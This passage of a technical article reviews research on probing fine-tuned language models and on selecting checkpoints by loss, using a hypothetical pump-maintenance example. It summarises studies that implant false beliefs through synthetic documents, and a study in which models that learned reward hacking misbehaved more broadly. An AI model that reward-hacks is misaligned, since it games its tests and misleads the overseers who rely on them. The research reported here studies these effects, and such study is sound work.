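The information should be something the model could have learned only from the fine-tuning data, and the texts should not contain it. If a text says that pump 4417 is at Thornby, a probe can recover "Thornby" from almost any model's activations, because the model has just read the word. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on probes for truth, warns that reading a fact stated in the prompt is easier than reading one the model has to infer.

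The texts should also use wording that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data, such as "An engineer rang about pump 4417." In a maintenance report, the station name comes right after the pump number, so the activations there will encode the station if the model can predict it, and the loss on the station name has already shown whether it can. The company learns more from a probe at a point where the text isn't about to name the station.

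*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows how heavily a probe can depend on wording. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to tell the two versions' activations apart. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.9997 for all five models. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For four of the models, the probes worked almost as well on a separate set of exam questions, but on paraphrases of the original questions, AUC dropped to near chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the probes relied on surface phrasing, though this doesn't fully explain why they transferred to the exam questions.

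The choice of token also matters. If the tokeniser splits "4417" into pieces, the activations at the first piece can't identify the pump, because the model has not yet processed the rest. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe scored 0.628 on one test when it used the activations at the last word of the statement, and 0.900 when it used those at the marker that closes the message. Anyone comparing models should locate the token by its role in the chat template, because some templates add more tokens at the end of the text than others, and counting back from the end can land on a different token in each model.

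### Training the probe

If the company has 40 stations, a linear probe gives each one a probability:

$$P(\text{station } k \mid h) = \frac{e^{v_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{40} e^{v_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the chosen token and layer. Training adjusts only the vectors $v$ and the constants $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. An even simpler probe for a yes-or-no property uses as its direction the difference between the average activations of examples that have the property and those that don't.

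Accuracy on the pumps used to train the probe is weak evidence of what the model has stored, because a linear probe with 4,096 activations per token can usually fit any labels on as many as 4,000 pumps. The investigator should therefore train the probe on some pumps, test it on others, and compare its test accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. If worn seals cause 70% of stoppages, always answering "worn seals" is right 70% of the time. Choosing the best of 80 layers by their scores on the test pumps also inflates the result, so the investigator should choose the layer using a third group of pumps.

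### Controls

Even a good score on new pumps may not be due to fine-tuning. Suppose again that every pump whose number begins with 44 is at Thornby. The digits are present in any model's activations, so the probe can learn the numbering rule from the digits alone and apply it to pumps it has not trained on. The investigator can detect this by repeating the procedure on the model from before fine-tuning. Only the difference between the two scores can be due to fine-tuning.

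A single probe trained to tell the two models' activations apart mostly detects that fine-tuning took place. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari found that probes can detect LoRA with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, whatever the training data contained. A better comparison is with the baseline model from the held-out tests, which was fine-tuned on reports with shuffled pump numbers, because it also has an adapter but no true facts about pumps.

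Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced another control for cases where the same items appear in the probe's training and test data. In grammar, for example, a probe might seem to read a word's part of speech when it has only learned that "walk" is a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the control as giving every distinct word a random label, then relabelling the whole dataset to match. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If a probe named the right station for 90% of pumps and the random station for 60%, its selectivity would be 30 points. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

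Low selectivity is ambiguous, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, even though other tests suggested that this probe could learn very little by itself. The activations identify the word, and the random label depends only on the word, so the activations may already contain most of what the control task needs. Keeping the test pumps out of the probe's training data avoids this problem, because the activations contain no information about a new pump's random label.

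A probe can also detect the template itself. If the engineers at Thornby write "unit" where everyone else writes "pump", and the test texts keep that habit, a probe could identify Thornby by the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether activations copied from one point in a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Copies from early points help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, so that the control probes could use only position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. The water company could likewise shuffle the station labels among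 texts that share a template and subtract the control probe's score from the real probe's.

### Changing the activations

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To test for use, the investigator changes the activations along the probe's direction and looks at the output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the fine-tuned and unmodified models on the same text and replace one component of the fine-tuned model's activations:

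$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{d\,d^\top}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

$P$ keeps only the part of the activations that lies along the direction $d$. If the model relies on $d$ for the station, it should stop naming Thornby when this part is removed, but still give the right cause for pump 4417. A stricter test replaces this part with the same part of the model's activations for a pump at another station, and checks whether the model then names that station.

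The investigator should repeat the change along directions unrelated to stations. Minder and colleagues point out that a random direction is too easy a comparison, since the later layers may ignore it. They instead used the difference between the model's activations at two random tokens of ordinary chat, a direction the model is more likely to use.

The size of the change can also make the test inconclusive. When Zolfaghari pushed activations along the probe's direction, only pushes large enough to disrupt the model's fluency had a measurable effect, so the experiment couldn't show whether the direction mattered. An unchanged answer is inconclusive too, because the model may also encode the station along other directions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a newly fitted probe could still read the information after the researchers had removed the first probe's direction.

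### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a useful test case because researchers know exactly what the model should have learned. They choose a false claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that take it for granted, and fine-tune another model on them. These documents vary much more than pump reports, so the method gives a good indication of what fine-tuning on generated text can achieve under favourable conditions.

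Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 24 false claims. Nine were egregious, such as the claims that gravity weakens with the cube of distance and that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Five were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air. Ten were false versions of events, five from before the model's training data ended and five from after. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with LoRA on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

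They compared this with two other methods. One was a system prompt asserting the claim, the most effective of 20 that a language model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another.

Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts:

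- **Use in related contexts.** The model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about burns in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without any mention of the claim.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
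- **Similarity to genuine knowledge.** They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and applied them to the claim.

| Method | Related contexts | Challenge | Standard truth probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly used the claim | Often gave it up | Mostly read as true | Detected as false |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly failed | Failed | Mostly failed | Detected as false |
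| Synthetic documents | Used it, except some egregious claims | Kept it, except some egregious claims | Read as true, except the most egregious | Plausible claims read as true |

The egregious claims were the ones that failed, and some failed only in part. The model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning didn't help models notice such conflicts. With up to 1,200 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-32B changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

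Direct questions were the weakest test. When Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and did badly only when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. The results for later events also need some care, because the unmodified model already leaned towards many of the false versions (the real events had been surprising) and because Slocum and colleagues left out replies in which a model declined to answer.

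They also varied the number of prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At the extreme, a single prompt produced only paraphrases of one description. Variety made little difference to how well the model answered direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related contexts. O'Neill and colleagues found much the same with far fewer examples. A team that tests its fine-tuned model only with direct questions could therefore wrongly conclude that variety doesn't help.

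Facts about pumps should be easier to implant than most of these claims, since nothing in pretraining contradicts them. But Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, to get the model to adopt a claim. Three passes over one pump report total only about 100 tokens.

### What the truth probes detected

The standard probe was a linear classifier trained on 200 true and false statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. An implanted claim passed if the probe classed the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Claims that came only from a system prompt mostly passed, although the models stopped asserting many of them when challenged. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tune has changed what a model has stored.

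Truth probes can also fail on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on every one.

For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true from false on these and 20 further topics, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The implanted true claims serve as a control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed those about later events and three of the five about earlier events.

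The probe detected more of the claims about earlier events when the implanted true claims were missing from its training data, so fine-tuning had left a detectable mark unrelated to truth. Even with those true claims included as a control, the probe may have relied partly on the documents' style. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features and found that some responded to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than web text did. A probe that identifies Thornby by its engineers' vocabulary has the same problem. Slocum and colleagues accept that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief.

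Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a measure that doesn't need true and false examples. They translated activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into the words those activations point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" while the model processed an answer that assumed a false claim. In the unmodified model, these words appeared well above the normal level. In 25 models, each fine-tuned on documents about one false claim, they appeared for other false claims but not for the one the model was trained on. This supports the finding that document training changes more than the output. A low count is less clear evidence if the model isn't assessing the claim.

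### Spread to other statements

If a model has absorbed a claim, statements that follow from it should also become more likely. The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with truth probes on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, the gap is the probe's average probability of truth for plainly true statements minus its average for plainly false ones. The other columns show how far fine-tuning moved the probability of the implanted claim and of 20 related statements. All figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

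| Fine-tuning data | Gap between true and false | Implanted claim | Related statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | – | – |
| False baking advice | 0.78 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.73 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics that varies by place | 0.67 | +0.54 | +0.16 |
| Travel booking dialogues | 0.88 | – | – |
| Assistant conversations | 0.89 | – | – |
| Mathematics problems | 0.75 | – | – |

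The implanted claim became more likely every time, but in two of the three cases the related statements did not. In the smaller model, the related statements became more likely in all three cases, by 0.05 to 0.27, but unrelated statements changed too, so some of that rise may not reflect inference from the claim. With only 20 statements per group, small shifts are weak evidence.

The post attributes the narrower gap to training on falsehoods, but the mathematics problems, which were not false, narrowed it almost as much as the false documents did on average. A change of subject or style may therefore be enough to narrow the gap, which is a reason to include plainly true and plainly false statements in any such test.

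Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found much larger side effects. They trained chat models on synthetic documents about invented behaviours, then asked whether unrelated things were real. Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. The gap between real and made-up names fell from 87 points to 31. Probes also showed a smaller gap, but mainly because real things looked less real. Both measures therefore show damage, but they differ on what changed. The water company should therefore include invented pumps in its tests. If the model is equally sure that a nonexistent pump is at Thornby, its confidence about pump 4417 is not evidence of what it has stored.

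*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented in 2026, found that implanted claims don't always affect what a model does. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of the model's answers to direct questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on downstream tasks. Fine-tuning on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did carry over to a downstream task. The result for synthetic documents seems to conflict with the results on smart ovens, but the baking claim is specific and determines what the code should say, while a view on the gig economy may have no definite consequence for a given task. The downstream tests also differed. Either way, the result is another reason not to rely on direct questions alone.

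*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tests how an implanted claim affects later training, which belief depth does not cover. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and models that learn it can start to behave badly in other ways. Telling a model during training that such hacks are acceptable largely prevents this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then endorsed that view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates.

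The protection failed. After learning to hack, the models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without the documents. In another experiment, models trained on documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical views did adopt those views after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. The claim they tested is about what is acceptable, not about a fact, so the result may not extend to facts about pumps. It does show that a model can pass most of the behavioural tests of belief depth and still respond to further training as though it had not adopted the claim.

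### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words. For a model fine-tuned on the false baking advice, the words included "culinary". Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, typically 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions made it write text much like its training documents.

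They gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. The agent identified the general subject 91% of the time, using at most five prompts to the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so 39% of the time, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also identified most of the specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

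Minder and colleagues propose that when every training document shares a subject, a model can lower its loss by encoding that subject all the time. This explanation applies directly to templates. They tested it with the replacement formula above, using the average difference as $d$. Removing the trace raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, and lowered it on ordinary web text in two of them. In the third, replacing activations along unrelated directions also did damage, so its result on web text is hard to interpret.

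Pump reports share their wording as well as their subject, so they would probably leave a strong trace. The trace would reveal that the company had trained its model on pump maintenance, which might matter if the company released the weights, but it would be evidence that the model had learned the template, not that it had stored the records. It also complicates probing, because fine-tuning shifts the activations on every text. A difference after "pump 4417" suggests a stored record only if it is absent after other pump numbers.

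Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text with 40,000 synthetic training documents weakened the trace considerably. Even 4,000 web texts made a clear difference, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. With 80,000, the text produced by adding the trace was almost no closer to the training documents than normal output. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace vanished with the first 4,000 web texts, but the model also learned the false claims less well. The drop in learning was much smaller in two other small models. A weaker trace may therefore mean that the model has learned less, so anyone who adds ordinary text should test again for the facts they wanted it to learn.

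## When loss is a sound guide for choosing a checkpoint

A fine-tuning program can report the held-out loss after every epoch with almost no extra work, whereas writing new questions, training probes and building control models all take effort. Practitioners use this loss to choose a learning rate, compare runs and decide which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to keep. It works well for some of these purposes and badly for others.

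### Runs that differ only in their settings

The best evidence for trusting loss comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of the company Baseten. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and three Llama models (1 to 8 billion) on data from four customer tasks, called support, leasing, security and docs. Each run used 5,000 examples for one epoch and trained either a LoRA adapter or all the weights, at one of several learning rates and batch sizes. Of 1,008 planned runs, 970 ended with a lower held-out loss than the original model. The other 38 all used LoRA at the highest learning rate.

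The researchers then tested the models from 224 of these runs, all on Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 200 test prompts from its task, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers using criteria the customer had helped write. For each model and training method, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between held-out loss and score. A correlation of −1 would mean that ordering the runs from lowest to highest loss also ordered them from highest to lowest score. The correlations ranged from −0.38 for Qwen3-8B with all its weights trained to −0.88 for the same model with LoRA.

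This is good evidence for choosing a learning rate by held-out loss. The method probably works better for rejecting bad settings than for telling good ones apart, because the learning rates for LoRA covered a hundredfold range and must have included some poor choices. The agreement disappeared in two of the sixteen combinations of task, model and method, where the eight runs had similar losses. In another test, the optimiser Muon reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW on all four tasks, by at most 0.012 nats, but the judged scores were about the same.

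The training data may also make loss look more reliable than it usually is. A model drafted each answer, the task's evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. A fine-tuned model with a low loss is therefore good at predicting text that passed the evaluator. The researchers acknowledge that this means the evaluator isn't independent. They also work for a company that sells model serving and training and so has a commercial interest in fine-tuning being predictable.

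The prompts in these tasks were long, averaging about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, so they presumably contained most of what a model needed for its answer. If so, a held-out example tests the same skill as a training example. The same would be true for the water company if it wanted a model to turn an engineer's notes into a report. But if it wants the model to remember why pump 4417 stopped, it needs to measure the loss on "worn seal" after a newly worded question about that pump, not the loss on reports about other pumps.

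In a one-epoch run without duplicates, even the training loss can be a fair guide, because its average over the last few batches is close to a held-out loss.

### Other models and other datasets

When the Baseten researchers compared the nine models before fine-tuning, held-out loss was a poor way to rank models from different families. Within each family, models with lower loss scored higher on every task, but across all nine the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but wrote worse answers. Tokenisation probably doesn't explain this, since Llama's tokeniser splits the same answers into about as many tokens as Qwen's or fewer, which should, if anything, raise Llama's loss per token. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three Llama models.

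*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared variants of a single 1-billion-parameter model whose pretraining had continued in different ways. Even among these closely related models, perplexity before fine-tuning was not enough to predict which would do best afterwards.

Comparing loss between datasets is also risky. In the Baseten runs, the dataset accounted for 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size together accounted for almost none. The researchers attribute most of this to token load, the number of answer tokens in the training set, which explained about 60% of the variation. Runs on datasets with longer answers ended with higher loss.

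Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of answer length from other differences, though. The researchers also estimated the lowest loss that Qwen3 models could reach with LoRA as model size increased. The estimates were 0.07 nats for support and 0.31 for leasing, although their answers had similar average lengths of 167 and 219 tokens. The estimate for docs, with answers of about 3,000 tokens, was 0.35. Extra tokens can also lower the average loss when they are templated, as in a standard disclaimer. The researchers instead compare datasets by improvement over the original model, but the choice of dataset also accounted for 69% to 88% of the variation in that measure, so the problem remains.

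Loss may be more useful for choosing data before training starts. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, fine-tuned more than 1,000 models and found that perplexity consistently predicted how well fine-tuning worked, often better than superficial similarity between the training data and the test did. The finding applies to choosing a dataset for a model and doesn't help with choosing a checkpoint.

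### More epochs

All the runs in the loss comparison lasted one epoch. In a separate experiment, the Baseten researchers trained the two 8-billion-parameter models and Qwen3-1.7B on the same 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs, with a separate run for each length. In every case, held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the judged scores held steady or rose.

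A low training loss can make a model look better than it is. In this experiment, a rising held-out loss made the models look worse at their tasks than they were. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model reads an engineer's notes, names the cause of a stoppage and is right nine times out of ten:

| | After two epochs | After eight epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 90% |
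| Probability of the correct cause when the model is right | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Probability of the correct cause when the model is wrong | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Mean loss in nats | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The loss has risen by 93%, but the model gives just as many correct answers as before. It has become more confident, which lowers the loss very little on the answers it gets right and raises it a lot on those it gets wrong. Even if its accuracy had improved to 92%, the loss would have risen by 54%.

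*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found a similar effect in pretraining on repeated data. Ordinary left-to-right language models continued to improve on multiple-choice tests after held-out loss began to rise. A model answers such a question correctly if it gives the right option a lower loss than the others, and the gap between them kept widening. Loss can also be a poor guide to the quality of written answers, because a good answer worded differently from the reference can have a high loss.

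Higher loss can still indicate a real problem. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models whose test perplexity rises while their test accuracy holds steady, and warns against relying on accuracy alone because such models become overconfident. If the water company has a human check only low-confidence reports, the eight-epoch model in the example would be much worse than the two-epoch one, because it would make its mistakes with near certainty.

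Longer training also did damage that neither the loss nor the task score measured. The Baseten researchers tested general instruction-following with IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Scores fell with more epochs in about half the cases. When all of Qwen3-8B's weights were trained on the support task, its score fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. Using LoRA did not prevent the damage, and training on one task also lowered scores on the other three. The researchers recommend about two epochs mainly because of this damage.

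Two eight-epoch runs on the support task reached almost the same held-out loss, 0.13 with a constant learning rate and 0.14 with a decaying one, but the first scored 0.15 on IFEval and the second 0.39. The constant-rate run lost far more general ability, so part of the damage comes from keeping the learning rate high, not from repetition alone. This was a single comparison, but it shows that two models can have similar loss on one task and perform very differently on others.

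With templated records, a rise in held-out loss may be a sign that the model is storing its training data, as it was for Zucchet and colleagues' models. So stopping at the lowest held-out loss is a poor rule for a team that wants the model to remember the facts in its records.

### Earlier cases of useful overfitting

Held-out loss and output quality were already known to diverge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on example answers written by people. The models overfitted by held-out loss after one epoch, but further training improved both human preference ratings and scores from a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose its final models.

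In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. They found no correlation between perplexity and answer quality, so they chose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) instead chose the checkpoint whose answers won most often in comparisons on 100 held-out prompts. That checkpoint scored 29.77% on a public test of answer quality, while an alternative, apparently the checkpoint with the lowest loss, scored 16.5%.

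In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took overfitting much further, training models on 2,000 short passages for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. The models then continued new texts by always picking the most likely token, and human raters compared the results with the original continuations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rated at least as good as the original rose from 25.6% to 42.9%, while perplexity on the original texts rose from 13.1 to 103 (a rise in loss from 2.6 to 4.6 nats). Fewer than 2% of the models' texts contained a copied passage longer than ten tokens, so the models were not simply reciting.

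Much of this gain came from reducing repetition. Models that always pick the most likely token tend to repeat themselves in long texts, and choosing tokens with some randomness reduces the problem without any training. With random choice, the original Llama model scored 38.5%, so this change alone achieved most of the improvement to 42.9%. Hyperfitting, as Carlsson and colleagues call it, is therefore strong evidence that perplexity can be a bad measure of writing quality, but it gives little reason to overfit a model that writes short pump reports.

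In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether hyperfitting only makes a model more confident. They sharpened the original model's probabilities until they were as concentrated as the hyperfitted model's, but its text stayed as repetitive as before. This result is almost guaranteed when a model always picks the most likely token, because sharpening doesn't change which token that is. A more informative result is that the hyperfitted model's most likely token differed from the original's in 43% of steps, so training had changed its choices as well as its confidence. The researchers measured quality mainly by variety of vocabulary, and varied nonsense would also score well on that.

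### Fresh examples or repeated passes

A team with enough data can train on more examples instead of repeating a smaller set. The Baseten researchers compared these options on three of their tasks, using LoRA and the two 8-billion-parameter models. For the same total number of training examples processed, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with the extra data, four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one and two epochs in every case.

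Held-out loss is a risky way to judge repetition, because the same study found that loss can rise without harming the task score. Some task scores were highest after four epochs, though each task test had only 50 examples. The IFEval scores are a stronger argument against more passes. They fell between one and four epochs in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for long worked reasoning. They fixed training at 51,200 steps and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

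| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Held-out loss rose substantially with more epochs, so selecting for the lowest loss would have led to the worst choice. Ren and colleagues had similarly found that eight passes over a small set of worked solutions beat one pass over a large set.

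Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish answers. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32, and an unfinished answer can't be correct. Solutions with wrong final answers were also about as useful for training as correct ones. Both results suggest that repetition taught the models how to work through problems rather than new knowledge.

The starting models may explain part of the disagreement over side effects. Kopiczko and colleagues used models with no instruction tuning, which had less instruction-following ability to lose than Baseten's models. They found that repetition caused less forgetting than training on more data, but they measured forgetting with MMLU. MMLU tests general knowledge by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, so a model that had stopped following instructions could still do well on it.

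Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that a team stop adding epochs once the model predicts nearly every training token correctly. Qwen3-4B, however, did best at 8 epochs, when it still got about 4% of training tokens wrong. On templated data, the team would need to measure accuracy on the slot tokens only. In the worked example, 50 of the 60 tokens are fixed, so a model that has learned only the fixed wording gets 83% of tokens right.

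### Choosing a checkpoint from one run

After a fine-tuning run, a practitioner has to choose among the saved checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested the usual rules for doing this on 75 runs, mostly in mathematics, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy, so the choice appeared to matter.

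Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss gave results 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 new commonsense reasoning runs, using a method they had fixed in advance, and the gap was 0.96 points. Both gaps are small, but keeping the last checkpoint is simpler and needs no held-out data.

Choosing a checkpoint by the accuracy of the model's answers beat choosing by loss, by 0.71 points in mathematics and 1.05 in commonsense reasoning, but had no clear advantage over keeping the last checkpoint. Larger held-out sets helped somewhat, raising accuracy in mathematics by 0.32 points when the set grew from 32 examples to about 300.

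Part of the difference between checkpoints is luck. When Chang and colleagues chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it scored 1.33 points higher than the last checkpoint on that half but only 0.05 points higher on the other half. A team that reports its best checkpoint's score on the questions it used to choose that checkpoint will therefore overstate the benefit.

The last checkpoint in these runs came at the end of a short, planned schedule of at most 756 steps, so the result doesn't mean that more training is always better. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) shows the risk of longer training with Llama-3.1-8B agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Held-out loss was lowest within the first few of 50 epochs, while success on both familiar and harder tasks could keep improving much later. But some late checkpoints were suddenly much worse,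 so it is worth testing several before keeping one.

### Does flatness add anything?

If loss can't always choose the better model, another cheap measurement might help. The experiments on models with equal pretraining loss suggested flatness, as measured by the trace of the matrix of second derivatives (the lower, the flatter). The Baseten researchers estimated this trace for their fine-tuned models from first derivatives only:

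$$\operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2 L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{k\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(k\mid x)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a context from the data and $k$ is a token drawn from the model's own predictions. The method works because the model's probabilities add up to one, so their second derivatives add up to zero and drop out of the average. The formula is exact only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. An overfitted model's probabilities don't, so the formula is a less reliable measure of its flatness.

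Across runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, flatness always predicted judged quality less well than loss did, and for one combination of model and method, flatter runs tended to score lower. The researchers conclude that flatness adds nothing reliable for choosing among such runs. It did slightly better in pairs of runs with losses within 0.01 nats of each other, where the flatter run scored higher 57% to 77% of the time.

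Flatness was more closely related to general ability than loss was. Among eight models, one trained with Muon and one with AdamW on each of four tasks, the flatter ones tended to do better on IFEval. The rank correlation with the IFEval score was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for loss. Muon's models were both flatter and better on IFEval for every task, so some other effect of the optimiser could explain the correlation. Running IFEval is a more direct test of general ability than measuring flatness.

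### Which measure to use

The table assumes that the team has kept its test questions out of training and does not report final results on the questions it used to choose the checkpoint.

| Comparison | Training loss | Held-out loss | Task tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates or batch sizes, with the same model, data, method and number of epochs | Usable in a one-epoch run without duplicates | A good guide, except between runs with similar losses | Use them to settle close calls |
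| Checkpoints from one run | Tends to favour the latest, whatever its quality | Often favours one that is too early | Better than loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint |
| More epochs or more data | Rewards repetition | Can penalise useful repetition | Necessary, with a separate test of general abilities |
| Models from different families | Not comparable | Not comparable | Necessary |
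| Different datasets or templates | Not comparable, though summed slot loss can compare templates for the same records | Not comparable as an average per token | Necessary |
| Whether the model has stored particular records | Useful on the slots, with unseen records as a control | Supplies the control | Prompts that ask for slot values can detect strong storage |
| Whether the model can use its facts in new wordings | No evidence | Useful only on the same facts in new wordings | Necessary |
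| Whether the model's confidence is reliable | No evidence | A useful warning | Accuracy alone is not enough |

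## Changing the data and the loss to discourage template memorisation

If tests show that a model has copied its records, or has stored facts it can't use, a team can change the training data or the loss. Changing the data first makes sense because it needs no new training code. The right change depends on the problem, since some methods that stop a model from copying its records also stop it from learning the facts in them.

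### Removing near-duplicates

Repeated text is the easiest cause of copying to remove. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated web text memorised about a tenth as much. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that the benefit depends on how often a sequence is repeated. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, a deduplicated model memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% without deduplication. Deduplication didn't help with sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because the filter had missed near-duplicates.

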